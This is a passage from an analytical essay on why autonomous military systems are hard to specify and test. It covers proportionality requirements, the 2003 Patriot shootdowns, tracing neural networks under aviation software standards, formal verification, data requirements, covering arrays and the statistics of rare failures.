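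It is harder to require the submarine to abandon its survey when the survey is no longer worth the risk. An engineer could express this rule as arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of finishing the survey, *V* the value of finishing it, *q* the probability of losing the submarine by going on, and *C* the harm from losing it. If turning back is worth zero, the submarine should go on when *pV* is greater than *qC*. With *p* = 0.7, *V* = 10, *q* = 0.1 and *C* = 40, going on is worth 7 − 4 = 3, so the submarine should continue. Now suppose the navy postpones the landing that depends on the survey, so *V* falls to 5 while conditions in the water stay the same. Going on is then worth 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, so the submarine should turn back.

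The tester can assess the submarine against this formula only after someone has supplied *V* and *C*. These represent a commander's priorities, which may change during the mission. She also can't judge the submarine's decision by the outcome of a single run, because a submarine that correctly takes a 10% risk of loss will sometimes sink, and one that wrongly takes a 60% risk will often return. She would need many runs, probably in a simulator, to tell good judgement from luck. Engineers can therefore write a testable requirement in advance, but they have to leave *V* and *C* blank until someone plans the mission.

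The hardest of the three cases is an armed drone that may attack only when the law of armed conflict allows it. The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

A tester can check part of distinction by putting tanks and school buses on a range and counting the system's mistakes. Testing with people is harder because their status can depend on what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian can become one while he takes part in the fighting. The tester knows whether an actor on her range is surrendering because she wrote his script, but in battle a soldier who lowers his rifle may not be surrendering.

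For proportionality, the tester may have no answer key. The rule compares the civilian harm and military advantage that an attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and the two have no common unit. Some answers are clear. For example, an attacker may not destroy an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry. For less obvious cases, the tester could put each scenario to five military lawyers. If all five would forbid the attack, she can fail a drone that makes it. If they split three to two, she can only record which lawyers the drone agreed with.

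Waiting until the drone is built to write the requirements would not make proportionality any easier to specify. Armed forces have never fully specified it for human commanders either. They expect a commander to judge reasonably and to answer for the judgement afterwards. A legal review of a new weapon does not decide in advance whether each later attack will be proportionate. However, a requirement can assign the decision. In its advice on writing requirements, the department recommends defining which decisions belong to the autonomous system, and an armed force could use that advice to leave judgements of proportionality to the commander who launches the drone.

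### Scoring decisions as well as results

Even when testers can tell whether a result is correct, they may not know what it shows about the system. Sparrow and colleagues divided a machine's decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and argued that testers must find out which of these went wrong. They conceded that the three cannot always be clearly separated.

Suppose the submarine turns back halfway through its survey. Its perception may have been flawed, so that it mistook a discarded fishing net for a mine. Its reasoning may have been poor, so that it identified a patrol boat correctly but predicted the wrong course for it. It may have lacked a necessary fact, such as the new date of the landing, in which case better reasoning would not have helped. Or it may have given its own safety too much weight. Sparrow and colleagues called this a bad choice, meaning one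 that is inconsistent with the mission's goals and priorities even though the machine's picture of the world is complete and correct.

These errors can cancel out. A submarine that flees from a fishing net on a day when the navy wanted it home has done the right thing for a bad reason. A pass would give the tester little reason for confidence beyond that day. To learn more, she needs a record of how the submarine represented its surroundings at each moment, in a form she can compare with the facts. Sparrow and colleagues warned that this is difficult because a machine's internal representation is usually nothing like a person's, and because a representation adequate for one mission may be inadequate for another.

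The record would help with perception and reasoning, because it can be compared with facts. It would help less with bad choices, because their definition depends on goals and priorities that someone must already have stated. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that researchers could assess decisions in a specific scenario but had no theory for assessing the quality of decisions in general. Seven years later, the department still listed the difficulty of putting numbers on qualitative goals as a limitation of its advice on requirements.

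### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew followed the written rules and killed two allies. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In that war it was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery began to track it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft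 answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's flight met all the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

Both countries found that the crew had obeyed the rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence by the crew and that American officials attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment.

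The British inquiry agreed that the equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about, but it also listed seven other contributory factors. One was the classification criteria in the Patriot's computer. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them "very broad", and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and specific to the threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules of engagement as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had misclassified it. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

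A Defense Science Board task force (2005) explained why such rules suited a war with heavier missile attacks. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, as it would need to be under heavy attack. But in the 30 days the task force examined, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force judged the missile defence a substantial success. However, it estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of possible opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could cause a death.

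How often a crew would be right to trust a Patriot's alarms depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are flying, as a made-up error rate shows. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and detects every real missile. In a war with 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a war with 1,000 friendly sorties and 200 enemy missiles, it would raise about one false alarm for every 2,000 true ones.

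The second aircraft that Patriots shot down is a less clear example. On 2 April, they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and became more confident because their reports matched. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same investigation, soldiers also violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the original misidentification, so this loss is not evidence that the rules failed even when people followed them.

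The Tornado case fits better, although the Patriot was not autonomous in the sense used here, because it applied fixed criteria and people decided to fire. In the British summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was operating without its usual links to headquarters. Someone could have written a better rule, since the inquiry described one, but that rule depended on knowing which enemy the battery would face. Engineers who set criteria for a system that may fight anywhere have a good reason to make them broad. Somebody then had to revise the criteria for Iraq, and the inquiry's findings imply that nobody did so adequately.

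The case also suggests that operators cannot always fill the gaps in a specification. This crew had a minute to decide, a poor view of the surrounding airspace and training that discouraged doubt, and people in that position add little judgement. The Defense Science Board recommended changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

### Four replies

Defenders of written requirements can accept much of this and still argue that better requirements would solve most of the problem, for example by narrowing the operating conditions. If the robot arm works in a locked cage with a bare bench and a single tool, "avoid everything else" is easy to specify and test. If an armed drone may attack only warships, in an area of open sea without civilian traffic, its attacks will rarely raise hard questions of proportionality.

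Restricting the operating conditions works when the military task is narrow. The department cautions that it may still not be enough to produce adequate requirements, because developers and testers also need a clear concept of operations. A restriction also assumes that commanders will use the system only in those conditions, but they may be under pressure to use it elsewhere. The Patriot's procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the Army used them in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Someone has to notice when the conditions no longer hold, and an enemy who knows the limits can try to create conditions outside them, for instance by sailing among fishing boats.

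Engineers can also state goals and prohibitions instead of actions. The department recommends specifying what the system should do, and how only when the method is itself a requirement. The Defense Science Board asked for tests that take the same approach in 2012. For the arm, the goal might be to put the tool in a tray within 30 seconds, and the prohibition never to touch a person. This leaves the designer free to find a path that no human would have chosen.

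Goals and prohibitions can still conflict, and somebody has to rank them. If a technician's hand is resting on the tool, the arm can wait and exceed the time limit, or reach for the tool and risk touching the hand. Ranking the prohibition first settles this case, but an absolute prohibition may stop the arm from working at all in a crowded workshop. A system may also reach its goal in an undesirable way that nobody thought to prohibit, such as by sweeping everything else off the bench. Some prohibitions also depend on the judgement that was hard to specify. For example, a tester can't check "Never cause excessive civilian harm" without knowing what counts as excessive.

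Using human performance as the standard avoids some of these definitions. Nobody has to write down what makes a good decision to abandon a survey if experienced captains can provide examples. Testers could give the same 200 scenarios to a group of captains and to the submarine, then check whether the submarine agrees with the captains as often as they agree with each other. The department lists human performance standards among its methods, and they suit tasks for which the services already train and grade people. They also suit licensing a machine for particular tasks, as if it were a human operator.

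The department acknowledges that suitable human standards may not exist, that some need expert interpretation, and that they may be hard to adapt to new kinds of machine. Its advice on requirements also warns that an efficient machine may do a task very differently from a person. Testers can follow both pieces of advice if they compare results and ignore methods, but for decisions such as abandoning a survey, the only results available are the captains' choices.

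Captains and software with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. Suppose 100 captains each misjudge 5% of unfamiliar situations, and each misjudges different ones. If they all meet the same new decoy, it will fool about five of them. If 100 submarines instead run identical software with the same 5% error rate, the decoy will probably fool none of them, but there is a 5% chance that it will fool them all. Sparrow and colleagues raised this possibility of identical failures across a whole force. A standard that a navy developed for individual captains would not reveal it.

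Finally, officials can write the requirements in stages and include testers in the work. The department considers it essential to involve people who know how to test autonomous behaviour, partly because they can notice when others are assuming that a machine must work as a person does. It advises the team to check requirements for contradictions, use measurable goals, record the constraints it has assumed, and leave room for changes and for failures that nobody has documented yet. For the arm, the team might use a formal check to find the contradiction between "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool" before building anything. The check could not reveal that the requirements failed to mention a coffee cup. The team would have to watch an early version of the arm knock one over, and then revise the requirement.

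This is the most practical of the four replies, but anyone who gives it must concede that the first version of the requirements will be incomplete. The approach also loses some advantages of agreeing on requirements before purchase, such as firm prices and a fair comparison of bids. Officials may be tempted to revise a requirement to match what the arm already does, and even an honest team finds only the gaps its trials happen to expose. A month without surprises after ten revisions may mean that the requirements are nearly complete or that the team has stopped trying new situations.

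## Can a learned component be traced to a requirement?

The argument's third premise is that engineers cannot trace the behaviour of a learned component back to particular requirements. How much this matters depends on what the tracing is for. A civil aviation software standard, which military regulators also use, explains this in detail.

### Tracing ordinary aircraft software

The standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, with a European equivalent called ED-12C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe it as the accepted means of approving aircraft software for both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) includes it among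 the existing frameworks that still apply to aircraft with artificial intelligence on board.

A requirement might be that a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 300 metres and slower than 150 knots with its wheels up. Engineers first break this into *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without asking further questions. These requirements specify, for example, which sensor supplies the height and what happens if that sensor fails. The programmer writes code for each one, and a tester then writes tests from the requirements rather than from the code.

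The records let an inspector follow the links in both directions. She should be able to trace each requirement to code that implements it and a test that checks it. If she can't, the software may lack a function. She should also be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement. If she can't, the software may do something that nobody wanted.

Records can be wrong, so engineers also measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code runs during the tests. Suppose the programmer silenced the warning on his workbench by adding an instruction to ignore a height of exactly 111 metres, then forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions 111 metres, so the tester has no reason to try it. The coverage report shows that the instruction never ran during the tests, and the engineers must add a missing test, write a missing requirement or delete the code.

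DO-178C requires more coverage as the consequences of failure get worse. At level C, for software whose failure would be major but not hazardous, tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, engineers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the three conditions in the wheel warning, this takes at least four tests: one with all three true and three that each make a different condition false. At level D, where a failure would be minor, the standard requires neither structural coverage nor links to individual lines of code.

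### Full coverage from a single picture

Now consider a neural network that recognises vehicles in pictures from a reconnaissance drone. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A few short loops in the program do this for every neuron. Engineers set the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on labelled pictures.

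If a tester feeds in one picture, all the loops run. Some neurons have positive totals and others negative ones, so the decision inside "max" comes out both ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Replacing every weight with a random number would make the recogniser useless, but the same picture would still give full coverage.

Coverage also fails to expose unwanted behaviour. The image classifiers that had learned to tell American from Russian equipment by the brightness of the picture had a fault much like the forgotten 111 metres, but no unexecuted line of code revealed it, because the shortcut was in the same weights that were used for legitimate classification.

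Tracing backward from the weights doesn't help either. An inspector who finds the number 300 in the warning software can ask which requirement it came from, but if she finds a weight of 0.0371 in the recogniser, the only answer is that training put it there. That weight may contribute to recognising lorries, tanks and buses at once, and retraining the network from a different random start would produce different weights that might work just as well. SAE International and EUROCAE's *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

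The recogniser as a whole can still have a requirement, such as identifying 95% of lorries in stated conditions, and a tester can check it much as she checked the radar. But the layer between that requirement and the finished software is missing. The Military Aviation Authority also says that a learned component differs from ordinary software mainly in the low-level requirements and their verification. The third premise is therefore right about the inside of the network, but wrong if it means that nobody can hold a network to a requirement.

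Some researchers have tried to make coverage useful for neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code, for instance by recording how many neurons have outputs above a set threshold during the tests. But even a network with random weights can score well on this measure. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) calls for new measures of whether a set of tests is adequate.

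### What formal verification can prove

One way to work around the missing layer is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested. For a neural network, the property usually consists of limits on the input numbers and limits on the output numbers. A computer searches for an input within the first limits that produces an output outside the second, or proves that none exists.

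The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each network had six layers of 50 neurons, with about 13,000 weights and constants, and took five measured inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

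Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property was, roughly, that the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as its best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, straight ahead and approaching fast. An engineer can write this as a few inequalities on the five inputs.

The proof relies on each neuron either passing on its total or outputting zero. Once the computer fixes which one each neuron does, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and standard methods can find any violation. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues split the problem into cases only when necessary, which avoided checking every pattern. They proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied, and for a different property they found an input that made a network give the wrong advice. They also showed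 that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

The vehicle recogniser poses a different problem, because nobody can write inequalities on pixels that mean "this is a lorry", which is largely why engineers use a network. Researchers therefore verify a substitute property, usually stability under small changes. They take a picture that the network labels correctly, allow every pixel to become slightly lighter or darker, and try to prove that "lorry" still gets the highest score.

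If a grey image has 100 × 100 pixels and each may change by up to two shades in either direction, each pixel has five possible values and such a proof covers 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, a number with nearly 7,000 digits. All of them would look like the same photograph to a person. The proof would probably not cover a picture of the same lorry a few metres further along the road, because many of its pixels would differ by more than two shades.

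Testers can try larger changes to a picture without having to prove anything about the network. In metamorphic testing, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, a tester might darken or rotate a picture and check that the label stays the same. The tester does not need to know the right label, which helps when there are thousands of unlabelled pictures. But a network that labelled everything "lorry" would pass every such test, and would also be perfectly stable under small changes.

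Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017, and researchers now compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the latest one, which had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and entrants had to choose their settings before seeing the final tests. The competition's networks can be far larger than those of ACAS Xu. The 2022 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though a tool may run out of time on a network of that size.

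Although the networks are larger, the competition's standard format still describes a property as limits on a network's input and output numbers, so the properties are no closer to "this is a lorry". Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, also warned that the number of possible states makes formal methods hard to scale for autonomous systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of networks among the methods that EASA is still exploring as evidence for approval.

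### Requirements on the data

Since engineers cannot write requirements for the weights, aviation regulators and standards committees propose to write them for the data that produces the weights. EASA calls the wider approach *learning assurance*: planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and also copes with inputs it hasn't seen. For the vehicle recogniser, the data requirements might include these:

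| Requirement on the data | Fault it might prevent |
|---|---|
| Each type of vehicle appears equally often in bright and dull light | The network uses brightness to tell vehicles apart |
| Two people label each picture separately, and a third settles disagreements | The network learns from wrong labels |
| No flight supplies pictures for both training and testing | The network scores well because it has seen nearly identical pictures |
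| At least 300 pictures show each type under camouflage netting | The network has never seen a netted vehicle |

These requirements restore some of the traceability that engineers lost. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a developer documents how it produced each version of a network, from raw data to finished model. If the drone mistakes a netted lorry for a bush, engineers can look up how many netted lorries were in the training set and who labelled them.

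The link from data to behaviour is still much looser than the link from a requirement to code. If a programmer corrects the height in the wheel warning from 30 metres to 300, an inspector can read the new line and see what it will do. But engineers who add 300 pictures of netted lorries and retrain the recogniser can find out only by testing it again whether it still misses netted lorries or has become worse at recognising buses.

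Good test data does allow one kind of guarantee that needs no knowledge of the weights. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 2% of 10,000 test pictures. If the pictures are independent samples from the conditions in which the drone will fly, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below

0.02 + √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2%.

The calculation is the same for 13,000 weights or 138 million. As with the radar trials, the result applies only to conditions like those sampled, so somebody still has to decide which conditions matter.

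Correct behaviour is again hard to write down in advance, because someone can require equal numbers of bright and dull pictures only after realising that brightness might matter. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's guidance as limited on this step of translating assumptions about how a system will operate into requirements for the network and its data.

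### The draft standard and EASA's guidance

The aviation industry is trying to settle these matters with a draft standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, which an American and a European standards body are writing together. Their committee began work in 2019 and described the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021).

The draft treats one or more networks, together with the software that prepares their data, as a single *machine learning constituent*. Engineers use the usual methods for aircraft systems at the levels above the constituent. Within it, they set requirements, manage the data, train the network and verify the result. They then install the network on the aircraft's computer and check that it performs as it did in training, because the small onboard computer may do the arithmetic differently. These steps form a W, which extends the V of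 ordinary systems engineering. *CoDANN II* (2021) describes the earlier research in which the regulator EASA and the company Daedalean developed the W.

According to the committee's slides, the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It excludes levels A and B, the two most critical, as well as information security and human factors. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Material on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

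Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic reservation from the FAA, which thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network they deliver. The FAA wants developers to set and meet requirements for measurable characteristics, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside the intended operating conditions. The objection seems fair, because a team could label its data perfectly, keep perfect records and still train a network that fails on netted lorries. But measurements on the finished network also depend on good test data, so the FAA's approach still needs data requirements.

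EASA has moved faster, at least in publishing guidance. In a summary for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe behaviour learned from data, and lists its recent guidance. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence, in response to the European Union's AI Act. A further draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June 2026, extends the concept paper to reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. In September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA's summary also suggests that authorities ask each applicant how it verified its model, which implies that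 no single method has become standard.

### Stopping at the component's boundary

A defender of the existing method can answer that nobody needs to trace anything inside the network. Engineers measure a radar receiver's electrical noise and design the rest of the radar to cope with it, without tracing the noise to a requirement. They could likewise measure the recogniser's errors and build the drone so that those errors do little harm.

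The Military Aviation Authority advises designers to make the learned part of an aircraft less critical, for example by adding conventionally developed safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. Engineers can trace these monitors to requirements, although the monitors can still have faults. The authority sees no prescribed way, at present, to resolve the safety risks without relying partly on the system's design.

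Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level is the clearest success so far. It is a small network that suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with FAA rules. Because bad advice would mostly waste fuel, the function is only level D, at which DO-178C does not require lines of code to be traced to requirements even in ordinary software. The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network, but it gives little guidance for levels at which that tracing is compulsory.

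Tolerating errors also requires knowing how they cluster. Suppose the recogniser misses 5% of lorries in single pictures, and the drone takes three pictures of each lorry. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a lorry in all three pictures is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the misses happen because one lorry in 20 is under netting, the recogniser will miss that lorry in every picture, so the probability is one in 20. The component meets the requirement "misses no more than 5%" in both cases, so a designer who relied on that requirement alone could be wrong about the drone's miss rate by a factor of 400.

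The system also needs something outside the boundary that can absorb the error. Ellis and colleagues distinguish modular designs, in which a learned component passes its results to a separate planner, from end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering. In an end-to-end design, almost all the behaviour is inside the boundary. The reply works better for modular designs, which were more common in industry and government when Ellis and colleagues wrote.

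Even in a modular drone, monitoring works better for flying than for choosing targets. If the network misjudges a landing field, a conventional height sensor can trigger a climb. If it mistakes a bus for a military lorry, a monitor that checks position, height and speed won't detect the error. Catching it requires a second way to recognise a bus. That could be a person with enough time and a clear picture, or another network, which would be just as hard to trace to a requirement.

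## Can tests cover the situations the system will meet?

The argument's fourth premise is that tests cannot cover the situations an autonomous system will meet. People who say this may mean that there are too many combinations of conditions to try, that the worst failures are too rare to appear in an affordable number of trials, or that the trials differ from real use. These are separate problems. For example, a faster simulator helps with the number of combinations, but it does not make an inaccurate simulation more accurate.

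### Thirty billion combinations

Testers of a drone that searches the ground for military vehicles might list 15 factors that could affect it. Five concern the weather (cloud, wind, rain, temperature and the angle of the sun), five the terrain (vegetation, slope, buildings, surface and snow), and five the other activity in the area (civilian traffic, wildlife, friendly aircraft, decoys and jamming). If each factor has five settings, there are 5¹⁵ combinations, or about 30.5 billion. Testing one every second would take about 967 years. The Department of Defense uses a similar list in its 2025 guidebook and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions" of combinations.

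These totals depend heavily on how finely the testers divide each factor. With three settings instead of five, the drone has about 14 million combinations, which would take less than six months to test at one a second. With ten settings, it has 10¹⁵. Conditions also change during a flight. If the drone meets one of the 30.5 billion combinations on the way out and another on the way home, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible flights.

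A simulator could run even 30.5 billion scenarios. If 10,000 processors each ran one scenario a second, they would finish in 35 days, and the Department of Defense expects faster-than-real-time simulations to examine trillions of scenarios. On a test range, a crew flying ten times a day would need more than eight million years. The number of combinations is therefore mainly an obstacle to live testing, and how much that matters depends on how far testers can trust the simulator.

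### Covering every pair in 45 runs

Live tests can cover only a tiny share of the combinations, and US defence regulations require testers to use statistical methods to choose them. One such method is the *designed experiment*, in which testers change several factors together in a planned pattern. Suppose the drone finds 96% of vehicles in clear daylight, 92% in rain and 90% at dusk. A tester who changed only one factor at a time would add the four-point loss from rain to the six-point loss from dusk and expect the drone to find 86% of vehicles in rain at dusk. If she tested all four combinations, she might discover that the true figure was 60%.

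With more factors, testers run a chosen fraction of the combinations and fit a formula to the results. If each of the 15 factors had only two settings, 16 runs would be enough to estimate the average effect of every factor, as long as the factors did not interact. This method works well for estimating effects, such as how much rain reduces performance, but less well for finding the one unusual combination in which the drone flies into a hillside.

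A *covering array* suits that second purpose better. It is a list of runs in which every combination of settings of any two factors appears at least once. The 15 factors form 105 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, so the array must include 2,625 combinations. Each run includes 105 of them, so an array needs at least 25 runs. There is a simple way to build one with 45 runs.

The five settings of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4. In each of the first 25 runs, all the weather factors share one setting and all the terrain factors share one setting, and the runs go through all 25 combinations of the two. The activity factors all take the sum of those two numbers, minus five if the sum is above four. For any two factors from different groups (weather, terrain or activity), these runs cover all 25 pairs of settings.

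These runs never combine heavy cloud with light wind, because all five weather factors have the same setting in each run. Another 20 runs fill this gap within each group. The factors in each group are numbered from 0 to 4, as are the settings. Each run uses a different combination of *m*, from 1 to 4, and *b*, from 0 to 4, and factor *j*'s setting is the remainder when *mj* + *b* is divided by 5. Any two factors in the same group go through all 20 combinations of unequal settings, and the first 25 runs already cover the equal ones.

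Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 125 runs, and a known design does it in 625. Testers could fly that many in a few months.

The 45 runs will expose a fault that occurs whenever heavy rain coincides with a low sun. They may miss a fault that needs four particular settings at once, because they include at most about 7% of the four-factor combinations. Testing with covering arrays therefore assumes that most failures arise from a few interacting factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives evidence for this in ordinary software, from failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most of the failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

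That finding makes sense for hand-written code, since a programmer rarely writes a rule that depends on ten variables at once. It is weaker evidence about a neural network that combines thousands of pixels in every decision. A network might fail only with a certain mixture of light, background, angle and paint, and nobody would have listed some of those as factors. The array is also reliable only if a fault appears every time its conditions occur. If the drone makes a mistake in rain with a low sun on one flight in ten, a single test flight in those conditions will probably not reveal the fault.

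### Failures too rare to see

A covering array can reveal that a combination causes failures, but it does not measure how often the drone will fail in use. Testers need repeated trials, sampled from the conditions of use, to estimate that rate. They use the same calculation as for the radar's 16 successes in 16 trials, but usually with 95% confidence instead of 80%.

Suppose the drone completes *n* independent flights without losing control. If its true probability of losing control on a flight is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

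*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Testers therefore need about 3,000 flights without a loss to show that the drone loses control on fewer than one flight in 1,000. If the plan allows one loss, they need about 4,750. As with the radar, such a test will fail many good systems. A drone that loses control on one flight in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of passing the 3,000-flight test. For a drone that loses control on one flight in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

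Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, which is affordable for a small drone. But one in 1,000 may be far too high for mistakes that kill people. The Patriot units in Iraq had perhaps millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so that rate could have meant thousands of misidentifications. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without an error.

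Civil aviation has used much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure must be 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would therefore take an average of about 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Testing would have to run even longer to estimate the failure rate well, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate.

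Repairing each fault as it appears does not help enough. Butler and Finelli of NASA used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program one at a time. The program's probability of failing on an input was 0.98 after the first repair, 0.0026 after the third and still 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the later bugs so rarely cause failures.

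Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayes' theorem to examine the same limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer with no prior opinion might treat every failure rate as equally likely. After seeing the system run for *t* hours without failure, she should give it a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running for another *s* hours without failure. She would therefore give a drone that has flown 1,000 hours without failure only an even chance of completing the next 1,000. To put the chance of failure in the next ten hours at one in a billion, she would need to see about 10¹⁰ hours without failure, the same figure as before. She could justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as the record of a very similar drone.

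Testing can take far less time when software receives inputs rarely, an exception that might help with autonomous systems. The figure of 1.14 million years is for software that handles ten inputs a second, as a flight control system does. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the software handled only one input an hour, and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 31.7 years. With 3,000 computers sharing the work, it would take less than four days. An unmanned submarine that decides once an hour whether to abandon its survey might seem to qualify.

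They doubted the exception would help much. When software decides slowly, it is usually because each decision takes a lot of computing, and testers must also check whether each answer was right. For the submarine, that means judging billions of decisions about whether a survey was still worth the risk. Testers couldn't take advantage of the computers' speed because there would be no agreed correct answer to check against, which is also why the requirement was hard to write.

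### Trials that differ from use

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet. Suppose the drone's recogniser makes a serious error on one flight in 2,000 over bare ground and one in 20 over snow. If 1% of the test flights are over snow, the error rate in testing will be about one in 1,000. If the army then uses the drone in a northern winter, with snow on 20% of flights, the rate will be about one in 100. More test flights in the original proportions would make the testers' estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low for that winter.

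They could correct this by reweighting the results if they had recorded the snow and could predict how often the drone would meet it. They can't do this for conditions they did not think of. For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Song, Engström and Runeson reviewed 45 papers, held a discussion with eight software practitioners and researchers, and interviewed five people in industry. They identified an unpredictable environment as one of the main difficulties, because a system can meet conditions its designers did not know about. Some interviewees believed that enough millions of kilometres of driving could show statistically that a car was safe. Song and colleagues replied that so much driving was too expensive and might still miss rare errors. The participants were few, chosen partly for convenience, and worked on civilian systems, so the study is better evidence of what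 testers find difficult than of how often cars or weapons fail.

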